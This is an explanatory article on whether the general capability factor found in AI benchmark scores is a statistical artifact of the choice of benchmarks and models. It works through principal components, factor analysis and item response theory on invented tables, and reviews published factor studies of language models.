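# Are general capability factors in AI benchmark data artifacts of which benchmarks exist?

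## What is a general capability factor?

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. A general capability factor is a statistical summary of that pattern. It places every model on a single scale from weaker to stronger, chosen to best account for the differences between models across all the benchmarks. The factor tends to be large in AI data. Zhu (2026) found in *One Capability or Many?* that one such factor accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores on twelve benchmarks.

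The idea is much older than AI. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolboys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. He calculated the correlation between each pair of abilities, a number that runs from −1 (one falls in perfect step as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (both rise in perfect step). All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between tone discrimination and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists now call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold. Spearman proposed that different intellectual activities all draw, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function", which he later called *g*.

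Spearman's main series included only 22 boys, but his observation held up. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single summary typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test data. Spearman worked from the correlations by hand, and modern methods applied to his table give a share of about 68 percent.

### From a table of scores to a factor

All of these analyses start from a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. The scores below are invented.

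| Model | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 75 |

The three benchmarks included in the analysis are its battery, and the five models are its model population. Real tables are larger and usually have many missing scores, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark.

Coding scores span 60 points here and history scores only 20, so a summary of the raw scores would mostly reflect coding, which accounts for 64 percent of the raw variance (the usual measure of spread, equal to the standard deviation squared). Analysts therefore standardize each score by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Maths has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15.8, so model A's 30 becomes −1.26. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of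 1, so all three count equally.

To find the correlation between two benchmarks, we multiply each model's two standardized scores, add up the products, and divide by the number of models minus one. For maths and coding, the products are 1.6, 0, 0, −0.4 and 1.6, so the correlation is 2.8 / 4 = 0.7. History has a correlation of 0.3 with both maths and coding. All three correlations are positive, so the table has a positive manifold, even though model E, the best at maths and coding, is second from the bottom in history.

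Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the standardized scores that varies most across the models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights could increase the variance without limit. Here the best weights are 0.64 for maths, 0.64 for coding and 0.43 for history. This weighted sum is the first principal component. Its variance, 1.9, is called its eigenvalue, a term from matrix algebra, because multiplying the table of correlations by the list of weights gives the same list, 1.9 times as large.

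The second component is the direction with the widest remaining spread that is unrelated to the first component. It contrasts history with the other two benchmarks and has an eigenvalue of 0.8. The third contrasts maths with coding and has an eigenvalue of 0.3. The eigenvalues add up to 3 because each of the three benchmarks has a variance of 1. Dividing each eigenvalue by 3 gives that component's share of the variance, which is 63 percent for the first, 27 percent for the second and 10 percent for the third.

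A model's score on the first component is its position on the general line. E scores highest at 1.35, followed by C (0.94), D (0.27), B (−0.40) and A (−2.16). A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it is related to the component. Multiplying the benchmark's weight by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the loading as a correlation, which is 0.88 for maths and coding and 0.59 for history. Some researchers, including Krakauer, instead report the weights themselves as loadings. These are smaller and shrink as more benchmarks are added, so loadings from papers that use different definitions are not directly comparable.

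The share of the first component ignores how the rest of the variance is distributed. Effective dimensionality takes in all the eigenvalues:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues and k is the number of benchmarks. Statisticians also know this quantity as the participation ratio. If one component holds all the variance, it equals 1; if k components share the variance equally, it equals k. For the invented table it is 3² / (3.61 + 0.64 + 0.09), or about 2.1, which is rather high for a battery whose first component takes 63 percent. With standardized scores the formula simplifies to k / (1 + (k − 1)m), where m is the average of the squared correlations. So effective dimensionality is really a restatement of how strongly the benchmarks correlate, and since squaring removes the sign, a low value does not by itself show that the correlations were positive.

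### Three ways to get one number

Principal component analysis summarizes all the variance in the table. Part of the variance in any benchmark is specific to that benchmark, because some models mishandle its answer format, some questions have wrong answer keys, and scores contain random noise. The method doesn't separate this variance from the variance that benchmarks share, so some of it ends up in the first component.

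Factor analysis separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f is its standing on one or more hidden factors, L is the table of loadings, and e is the errors specific to each benchmark. Principal component analysis amounts to setting e to zero. In this framework, a general factor is one hidden variable on which all or nearly all the benchmarks load. In the invented table, a single factor with loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.36 reproduces the three correlations and accounts for 51 percent of the total variance, compared with 63 percent for the first component. The drop is largest for history, because little of what it measures is shared with the other benchmarks. The same happens with human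 test data. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, ran both kinds of analysis on small batteries drawn from the same 42 mental tests. The general factor accounted for about 52 percent of the variance by principal components but 40 percent by factor analysis, and the inflation was worst for the tests most weakly related to the general factor. Many studies still use the first component as an estimate of the general factor, which is tolerable for ranking models but less so for measuring how dominant the factor is. The percentages can also mislead because some papers divide by total variance and others only by the variance that the benchmarks share. As Zhu notes, an analysis that keeps a single factor credits it with 100 percent of the shared variance by construction.

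Item response theory comes from educational testing and models the chance of a correct answer directly. In the version that Kearns uses, that chance is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the ability of the model under test and β is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. The guessing rate c is 0.25 for a question with four options. The discrimination α sets the slope of the curve, and so how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. Suppose one model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty and another's is one unit below. With four options, they answer correctly 80 and 45 percent of the time if α = 1, and 96 and 29 percent of the time if α = 3. Kearns shows that the same curve can describe a whole benchmark's average score if its questions are about equally hard. The curve levels off at the top and bottom, as real scores do, which the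 straight-line methods above do not allow for. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, analysts can also compare models that took different, partly overlapping sets of benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses this kind of method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fits one score per model to results on many benchmarks. But a method that gives each model a single θ assumes one dimension from the start, so a plausible-looking ability scale is not evidence that one dimension is enough.

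### How many factors are real?

Principal component analysis always returns as many components as there are benchmarks, even for random numbers, so analysts need a rule for which ones to keep. A common rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the average for standardized data. It keeps too many components when the table is small, because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1.

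Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large the eigenvalues could be by chance. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size without any real correlations, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a component of the real data only if its eigenvalue exceeds its random counterparts. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the procedure as sequential, with the second component tested only if the first passes. Horn compared each real eigenvalue with the average of its random counterparts, but later practice is to require that it exceed 95 percent of them. The tables can be filled with new random numbers, as in *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026), which used 500 such tables. Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle each column of the real scores separately, which keeps every benchmark's distribution and breaks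 only the link between columns.

Krakauer shuffled his data 10,000 times to set a threshold for each eigenvalue. In one analysis of six benchmarks and nine AI models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which counts as a factor under the Kaiser criterion but falls below the shuffled-data threshold of 1.92. The first eigenvalue, 3.73, exceeded its threshold of 2.91. But a value of 2.91 out of 6 is 48 percent of the variance, so with only nine models, a first component can explain nearly half of the variance by chance. The share of variance a first component explains therefore means little unless the number of models is also reported.

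The invented table would fail this test, so its 63 percent is not evidence of a general factor. With five models, shuffling gives a given pair of columns a correlation of at least 0.9 in absolute value one time in twelve, and a single correlation that strong raises the first eigenvalue to at least 1.9.

Parallel analysis performs well in simulations, and when it errs, it usually finds too many factors. But it can miss weaker factors when the first is very strong, which matters for AI data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) attributes this weakness to the method's sensitivity to large signals. When the first factor accounts for at least three quarters of the variance, a one-factor result from parallel analysis is therefore weaker evidence that no other factors exist. Dobriban and Owen devised a variant that removes each accepted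 factor before testing for the next.

### What "artifact" can mean

People who call a general factor an artifact may be making different complaints. One is that the factor follows from arithmetic, since any table has a first component, and if all the correlations in the table are positive, every benchmark gets a positive weight. *The dependability of general-factor loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009) recounts how the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked human *g* along these lines, with principal component analysis as his main target. The complaint is correct about the component, but the method does not force coding and history scores to rise together. If they do, that is a fact about the models and the tests. The choice of method also matters less than Gould thought. When Arthur Jensen and Li-Jen Weng extracted a general factor from the same 24 human tests in ten different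 ways, the loadings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91.

Another objection is that the factor depends on the choice of tests. Its most persistent proponent was the psychologist John Horn, who invented parallel analysis. He regarded *g* as a hodgepodge of distinct abilities whose make-up depended on the tests chosen. John Carroll, who believed in a general factor and had reanalysed more than 460 data sets, conceded that its ingredients "flavored" it. A battery artifact is any feature of the factor that would change under another reasonable choice of benchmarks. Model E's first place in the invented table is an example. When the coding column is removed, E drops to third, behind C and D. The first component still accounts for 65 percent of the variance, practically the same as before, so its share of variance doesn't reveal the change in ranking.

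The choice of models can distort the results just as much. A population artifact is a feature that would change under another reasonable choice of models. In the invented table, the positive manifold is a population artifact because it depends on model A, which is worst at everything. Without model A, history's correlations with maths and coding fall from 0.3 to −0.4. Psychologists worry less about this because they can draw their subjects from a natural population, but AI models are not such a sample. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so a table that spans several years contains early models that are bad at everything and late ones that are good at everything. Kearns doubts that it makes sense to speak of a "population" of models at all, partly because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

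A direct way to test whether a general factor is an artifact of the test battery is to check whether independently built batteries rank the same models alike, and the AI evidence should be held to this test. In the equivalent test on people, *Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) extracted a general factor from each of five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen, then correlated the factors. Seven of the ten correlations were 0.95 or higher. The other three all involved one battery of four very similar pattern-completion tasks, and the lowest was 0.77.

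These are correlations between estimated factors, with most of the measurement error removed, so rankings by actual scores would agree somewhat less. Agreement also depends on the number of tests in each battery. Major estimated how closely the general factor from a small battery would match the true one, and got averages of 0.92 for batteries of eight tests, 0.88 for four and 0.79 for two. He concluded that small batteries are not accurate enough for theoretical research, especially when the analyst uses principal components. Two AI batteries of four benchmarks each could therefore disagree noticeably even if a solid general factor underlay both.

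Agreement between batteries can also be misleading. If both omit the same kind of task, their scores will agree, but neither will reflect how well models do that task. And if the table includes a few weak models like A, almost any two batteries will rank them at the bottom and correlate well for that reason alone. So researchers need to repeat the comparison among models of similar age and strength, where smaller gaps in ability inflate the correlation less.

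## What have factor studies of AI models found?

Researchers have applied these methods to AI benchmark scores since 2023. Nearly all of them found one large dimension, but the number of factors they report ranges from one to eight. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they handled the data.

### The studies before 2025

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran what Kearns describes as the first latent-factor study of language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They took the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of language-model tests, and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text), based on the tasks with high loadings.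 Together the factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance.

A sample of 29 is very small for factor analysis, and the model fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when analysts usually want 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, also produced three factors with mostly the same tasks on each. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, provided stronger evidence for more than one factor. It correlated 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling, and those correlations should not have opposite signs if models differed only in general strength. However, one model accounts for much of the negative correlation. The eight instruction-tuned models averaged −0.78 on language modelling, but only −0.32 without the smallest InstructGPT model, which scored −4.00.

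In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The correlations between their twelve tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The average was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of tests taken by people.

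Ilić and Gignac had predicted a general factor above four narrower ones for reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and reading. That model failed, producing impossible negative variances for two of the four narrower factors. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly. A bifactor model did fit, after some adjustments for pairs of very similar tests. In this model, every test loads on the general factor and some also load on a narrower one, here a combined factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. But nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and none involved spatial problems. Ilić and Gignac concede that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

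Ilić and Gignac named the general factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word intelligence. An intelligence test has to present problems that are new to the test-taker, and language models are trained on so much text that the problems may not be new to them. Gignac had argued elsewhere that current models therefore show achievement or expertise more clearly than intelligence, like a well-prepared student in an exam. His paper with Ilić leaves the question open, since one would expect a positive manifold in either case.

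In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance and the first three for about 97 percent. The first was roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. Within a family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues wanted the components mainly to predict performance on other tasks, and they warned that such an analysis depends heavily on the chosen models and benchmarks. Their 97 percent is also less impressive than it looks next to the 82 percent of Burnell and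 colleagues, because eight benchmarks yield only eight components in total.

### Newer batteries

Most of the tests in these early tables are no longer used. Krakauer, whose study tracks the first component over time, notes that later models have no scores on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, two commonsense tests that were standard before 2025.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the dozen benchmarks that carried most of the weight, individual weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

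The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on visual tests and the hardest mathematics. The analyst struggled to interpret this pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The analyst named it "Claudiness" and took it as slight evidence that developers' priorities help shape the pattern of scores.

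Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found many more factors. They ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, including sentiment classification, summarization, and medical and legal questions. They used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis, and kept eight factors, which they called skills. These range from general language understanding to graduate-level reasoning.

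The eight factors were stable on this table. When Maimon and colleagues left out one task at a time, the factors rotated by at most 2.4 degrees, and when they left out a random 30 percent of the models, by less than 14 degrees. This stability doesn't establish that eight is the right number, and some of the skills are weakly defined. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, and on "truthful instruction generation" it is 0.33, whereas loadings on the first factor reach 0.86.

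*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied the same extraction method to the scores of 156 models on ten current benchmarks, including a programming test, a mathematics competition, a test of work in a computer terminal and GPQA Diamond. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance. All ten loadings were high, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

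The studies described so far relied mainly on questions and short tasks. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (*Messier*, 2026) collected results for AI agents, which work through many steps in an environment such as a code repository or a web browser. They sorted 30 benchmarks into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, office work, graphical interfaces, and function calling (choosing and using software tools). They then used item response theory to estimate each model's ability in each group. For the 55 models with results in at least two groups, the first component of the five abilities accounted for 54.8 percent of the variance, and it took three components to reach 80 percent. When they repeated the analysis with single benchmarks instead of groups, the first component accounted for 25.0 to 33.5 percent, and it took four to eight components to reach 80 percent.

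*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a higher figure for a second collection of agent benchmarks, with the first component accounting for 73.7 percent of the variance across eight models and the first two together for 81.9 percent. All eight models ran in the same harness, the software that passes a model's output to the environment and returns the results. When the analysis also included other harnesses, giving 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks, the second dimension corresponded to the harness, so a second dimension in agent data is not necessarily a trait of the models.

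| Study | Models | Battery | Method | How the number was set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis, correlated factors | Hull method | 3 factors, 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Bifactor model | Model fit | General factor 65.6%, plus one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Principal components | Share of variance | First nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
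| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | Parallel analysis | First about 50%, second borderline |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | Kaiser criterion and 85% of variance | 8 factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | Parallel analysis | 1 factor, 75% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, groups | 55 | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | Principal components | 80% of variance | First 54.8%, 3 components |
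| Krsteski and colleagues, single benchmarks | 162 to 169 | 9 to 28 agent benchmarks | Principal components of ranks | 80% of variance | First 25.0 to 33.5%, 4 to 8 components |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | Agent benchmarks | Principal components | Share of variance | First 73.7%, first two 81.9% |

### Why the counts differ

Burnell and colleagues report three factors, whereas most other studies report a single dominant dimension. Factor analysis determines how much variance three factors account for together, but not where their axes should lie. Analysts therefore rotate the axes until each test loads mainly on one factor, which makes the factors easier to name. Rotation leaves the total variance explained unchanged but divides any general factor among the rotated factors.

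The average correlation can be used to undo this. For k tests with an average correlation of r, an equally weighted sum of the standardized scores accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variance. The first principal component uses the weights that maximize this share, so it accounts for at least as much. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, it must have accounted for at least 58 percent. If Burnell and colleagues had stopped at principal components, they could have reported a dominant general dimension from the same scores.

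They allowed their rotated factors to correlate, so the general factor still partly shows up in the correlations between them. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Reasoning and language modelling correlated only 0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Maimon and colleagues assumed uncorrelated skills, so a general factor in their data could not show up as a correlation between skills. Their finding of eight skills is therefore not evidence against a general factor.

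The percentages also depend on whether a study uses components or factors. By the same formula, the first principal component of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests must account for at least 75 percent of the variance, about ten percentage points more than their general factor does.

Maimon and colleagues ran both methods on their table of 60 models and 44 tasks. The strongest dimension was much the same in both. The later dimensions differed more, with similarities between matching dimensions ranging from 0.93 down to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical loadings. Rankings of the models along matching dimensions correlated only 0.49 to 0.73. Several of the principal components were based on a single task. This suggests that a large first dimension doesn't depend much on the method, but later ones do.

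They also argue that factor analysis is more valid than principal component analysis because its results agree better with human judgment, which they measured using rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.28 for the average of the component scores. This is weak support because 13 models is a small sample, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so an average over several components has no clear meaning. A plain average of the task scores also correlated more strongly with the ranking than either, at 0.86.

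Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from their rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, while Maimon and colleagues used the more lenient Kaiser criterion but also required the factors to explain at least 85 percent of the variance together. A single factor that explains 75 percent, like the one Haznitrama and colleagues found, would fail that requirement however strong the evidence for it.

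Fixed percentages can mislead in another way, as the five groups in *Messier* show. Suppose the groups shared only one general factor, which explained 54.8 percent of the variance, and the remaining 45.2 percent were spread evenly over the other four components, at 11.3 percent each. The running total would be 54.8, 66.1, 77.4 and 88.7 percent, so reaching 80 percent would take four components. Krsteski and colleagues needed three. Their count is compatible with one shared dimension plus a good deal of variance specific to each kind of work, so it doesn't show that there are three shared abilities.

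Missing scores affect their analysis of single benchmarks even more. Krsteski and colleagues ranked the models within each benchmark and gave models with no result the average rank, which pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose two benchmarks truly correlate 0.8, and each lacks scores for a random half of the models. Only a quarter of the models then have both scores, so the covariance falls to a quarter of its true value, while each benchmark's variance falls only to half. The correlation therefore drops to 0.4. With 28 benchmarks like these, all correlating 0.8 with each other, the first component would shrink from 81 to 42 percent of the variance.

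The real data have larger gaps than this example. The biggest table in that analysis has 169 models and 28 benchmarks, or 4,732 cells. The corpus's counts of agents per benchmark add up to 1,063 across all 30 benchmarks, so more than three quarters of the cells must contain filled-in averages. The low shares of 25.0 to 33.5 percent are therefore weak evidence of how strongly agent benchmarks correlate. The 54.8 percent for the five groups may be too low because Krsteski and colleagues filled those gaps with averages too.

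Other ways of filling gaps can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which tends to reproduce whatever correlations the table already has. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also works from a completed table, with 133 benchmarks, but it checks for this problem using only reported scores. In that check, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first component. The paper also tests the number of dimensions differently, by hiding some known scores and finding how many components best predict them. Two components predicted the hidden scores best, one for general capability and one that separates domains.

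Results also depend on whether a study analyzes whole-benchmark scores or answers to single questions. A benchmark score is an average over hundreds of questions, and averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median of 300 questions, and the average correlation of 0.73 fell to 0.63 among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer. Krsteski and colleagues cite a study called BenchScope, which found roughly five times as many dimensions in answers to single questions as in whole-benchmark scores. Some of these extra dimensions may be real skills that the averages hide, while others may only reflect a few questions with similar wording or the same source. Counting the dimensions doesn't show which are real skills.

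Finally, a first component doesn't always describe differences between models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that the first component explains 95 percent of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 tasks. But its table appears to have tasks as rows and models as columns, the reverse of the usual layout, and the analysts standardized the columns. This sets every model's average to zero, which removes the differences in overall strength that a general capability factor is supposed to capture. The 95 percent then reflects that the ten models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, so it isn't comparable with the other percentages.

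### Which findings recur

Nearly all correlations between benchmarks are positive, and the few exceptions are small, such as the −0.05 between a truthfulness test and a grammar test in Burnell and colleagues' data. The studies also repeatedly find a large first dimension. It accounts for between about half and four fifths of the variance wherever an analyst reported its size or the average correlation allows a lower bound, except in the *Messier* tables that consist mostly of filled-in averages.

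Studies differ in how many dimensions they find beyond the general factor, and mostly in what those dimensions represent. The second dimension is "Claudiness" in one study, the harness in another and subject domain in a third. The closest to a repeated result is a split that separates reasoning or mathematics from knowledge or comprehension. Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning and comprehension, Ilić and Gignac needed an extra factor for knowledge and reading, and Ruan and colleagues found a second component that emphasized mathematics and coding.

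A benchmark's place in the factor structure can also differ between studies. GPQA has the highest loading in Haznitrama and colleagues' battery and the highest weight in Epoch AI's. But in Maimon and colleagues' eight-skill solution, it belongs to the last factor, far from the tasks that define general language understanding. The open models in that study were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and probably scored close to guessing on such hard questions.

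The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, Ruan and colleagues, and Maimon and colleagues all used material from MMLU, HellaSwag and the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, so their results will tend to agree.

Krsteski and colleagues came closer to comparing separate batteries. They fitted a single ability score to their whole corpus of agent results and compared the ranking with Epoch AI's index. The rank correlation was 0.84 across 74 models. That agreement is substantial given that the two collections contain a different mix of work, but they share at least four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, GSO, OSWorld and TheAgentCompany.

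## What does the mix of tests change mathematically?

The batteries in these studies range from six benchmarks to more than fifty, and size alone affects the share of variance that the first component accounts for. Suppose that k standardized tests all correlate r with one another. Each row of the correlation table then contains a single 1 and k − 1 copies of r. Every row has the same sum, so the best weights are equal. The row sum is the first eigenvalue, and dividing it by the total variance, k, gives the share:

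(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The same formula gave a lower bound on the share of variance explained by Burnell and colleagues' first component, but it is exact when all the correlations are equal. If every correlation is 0.6, the first component accounts for 70 percent of the variance in four tests, 64 percent in ten and 60.4 percent in a hundred, although the tests are equally closely related in all three cases.

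The formula can be rewritten as r + (1 − r) / k, and the difference comes from the second term. The first term, r, is variance that the tests share. The second is variance specific to single tests, which shrinks as tests are added. In a factor analysis, the general factor would account for 60 percent of the variance each time. Even if four tests were completely unrelated, the first component would account for 25 percent.

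When benchmarks are highly correlated, how many there are has little effect on the first component's share of the variance. Ruan and colleagues' first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance in eight benchmarks, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.77. With the same average correlation, the share for 44 benchmarks would be 78 percent. So the number of benchmarks can't explain why Epoch AI found only about 50 percent with newer ones, and the correlations in its data must have been lower.

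### Why the weights are all positive

Epoch AI's first component had a positive weight on every benchmark. This adds no evidence for a general ability beyond the positive correlations themselves. If every correlation in a table is positive, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that all weights on the first component have the same sign, which analysts make positive by convention.

If all the tests correlate positively, the component with the most variance gives them all nonzero weights of the same sign. To get the variance of a weighted sum, one multiplies the weights of each pair of tests by their correlation and adds up the results. A pair with one positive and one negative weight therefore reduces the variance. If both weights are made positive, the pair increases the variance instead, and the squared weights still add up to 1. The component can't give a test a weight of zero either,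 because any test that correlates positively with the rest can add some variance.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a first component can have uniformly positive loadings even when some of the tests are practically unrelated, as Floyd and colleagues point out. Suppose a coding test correlates 0.6 with a maths test and 0.6 with a writing test, while maths and writing correlate −0.1. The first component accounts for 60 percent of the variance, with loadings of 0.98 for coding and 0.65 for each of the others. Those loadings don't show that the positive manifold has failed, so a study needs to publish its correlations as well.

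### A battery with two domains

Benchmarks in one domain usually resemble each other more than they resemble benchmarks in another. Suppose a battery covers mathematics and cybersecurity, and any two tests correlate at 0.8 if they share a domain and at 0.3 if they don't.

With three maths tests and three cyber tests, each row of the correlation table contains a 1, two 0.8s and three 0.3s, which add up to 3.5. Because every row has the same sum, the first component gives each test the same weight, 0.41. This component accounts for 3.5 / 6, or 58 percent, of the variance, and its correlation with each test is 0.41 × √3.5 = 0.76. The second component contrasts the two domains and accounts for another 28 percent.

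Now replace two of the cyber tests with maths tests, which leaves five and one. The rows no longer have equal sums. Let u be the weight on each maths test and v the weight on the cyber test. Multiplying the table by the weights has to return the same weights, λ times as large, so

- for each maths test, u + 4(0.8u) + 0.3v = λu
- for the cyber test, 5(0.3u) + v = λv

Eliminating u and v leaves λ² − 5.2λ + 3.75 = 0. The larger solution is 4.33, which is 72 percent of the total variance of 6. The weights are 0.44 for each maths test and 0.20 for the cyber test. Multiplying them by √4.33 gives correlations of 0.91 with each maths test but only 0.41 with the cyber test.

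So the share rose from 58 to 72 percent while the component became a much worse guide to cyber ability. This can happen because the share is the average of the squared loadings over the tests in the battery. The component now accounts for 83 percent of the variance in each of the five maths tests and 17 percent in the one cyber test, which averages to 72 percent. If all six tests were maths tests, the share would be 83 percent, and the component would correlate only 0.33 with a cyber test outside the battery.

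Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem if the mix stays the same. With fifty maths tests and ten cyber tests, the correlation with each cyber test is 0.40, about the same as with five maths tests and one cyber test. A large battery averages out the peculiarities of single tests, but it doesn't correct for having too many tests of one subject.

The number of factors changes too. In the balanced battery the second eigenvalue is 1.7, and with a reasonably large sample of models most rules would keep two components. In the battery with a single cyber test it is 0.87, so the Kaiser criterion would keep only one. Factor analysis wouldn't reveal a second factor either. One factor with loadings of 0.89 on the maths tests and 0.34 on the cyber test reproduces every correlation exactly, because there is no second cyber test with which the first could form a separate factor.

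### How strongly do real domains correlate?

The invented 0.3 is low compared with the correlations Epoch AI reports for actual benchmarks. Epoch AI correlated every pair of benchmarks in a set chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Using 0.79 and 0.68 in the two-domain example gives a very different result.

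| Maths and cyber tests | Share (0.8 within, 0.3 between) | Correlation with each cyber test | Share (0.79 within, 0.68 between) | Correlation with each cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 58% | 0.76 | 77% | 0.88 |
| 4 and 2 | 63% | 0.54 | 78% | 0.85 |
| 5 and 1 | 72% | 0.41 | 80% | 0.82 |

The component's correlation with the cyber test falls only from 0.88 to 0.82 when maths tests replace two of the three cyber tests. With no cyber tests in the battery, the component would still correlate 0.75 with a cyber test outside the battery. How much the mix of benchmarks affects a general factor therefore depends mainly on how strongly the domains correlate. If tests from different domains correlate nearly as strongly as tests within a domain, almost any mix will produce a similar factor.

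That protection comes from the models, though, not from how the score is built. Even with Epoch AI's medians, the five maths tests together carry about five and a half times the weight of the cyber test, so a developer who improved only a model's hacking skills would hardly move its score. The score tracks cyber ability only as long as models that are good at maths are also good at hacking.

The Epoch AI figures are uncertain because the page reporting them is inconsistent. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for the same category and 0.68 for different categories, but its description of the methods swaps them. The summary is probably right, since an Epoch AI newsletter post matches it, and it would be odd if benchmarks on different subjects agreed better than benchmarks on the same one. The page also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.

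The categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for cybersecurity, so using 0.68 for cyber tests is an assumption. The figures are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. Epoch AI chose them because scores flatten out as models approach the top of a benchmark. The calculation above therefore describes a component of the models' ranks, and a component of their scores could behave somewhat differently.

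Some pairs of benchmarks may also have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Individual correlations based on so few models are therefore unreliable, though a median over many pairs is steadier.

A more serious problem is that the models come from different generations. METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI notes that such a wide spread raises the correlations between benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that different benchmarks can rank them differently.

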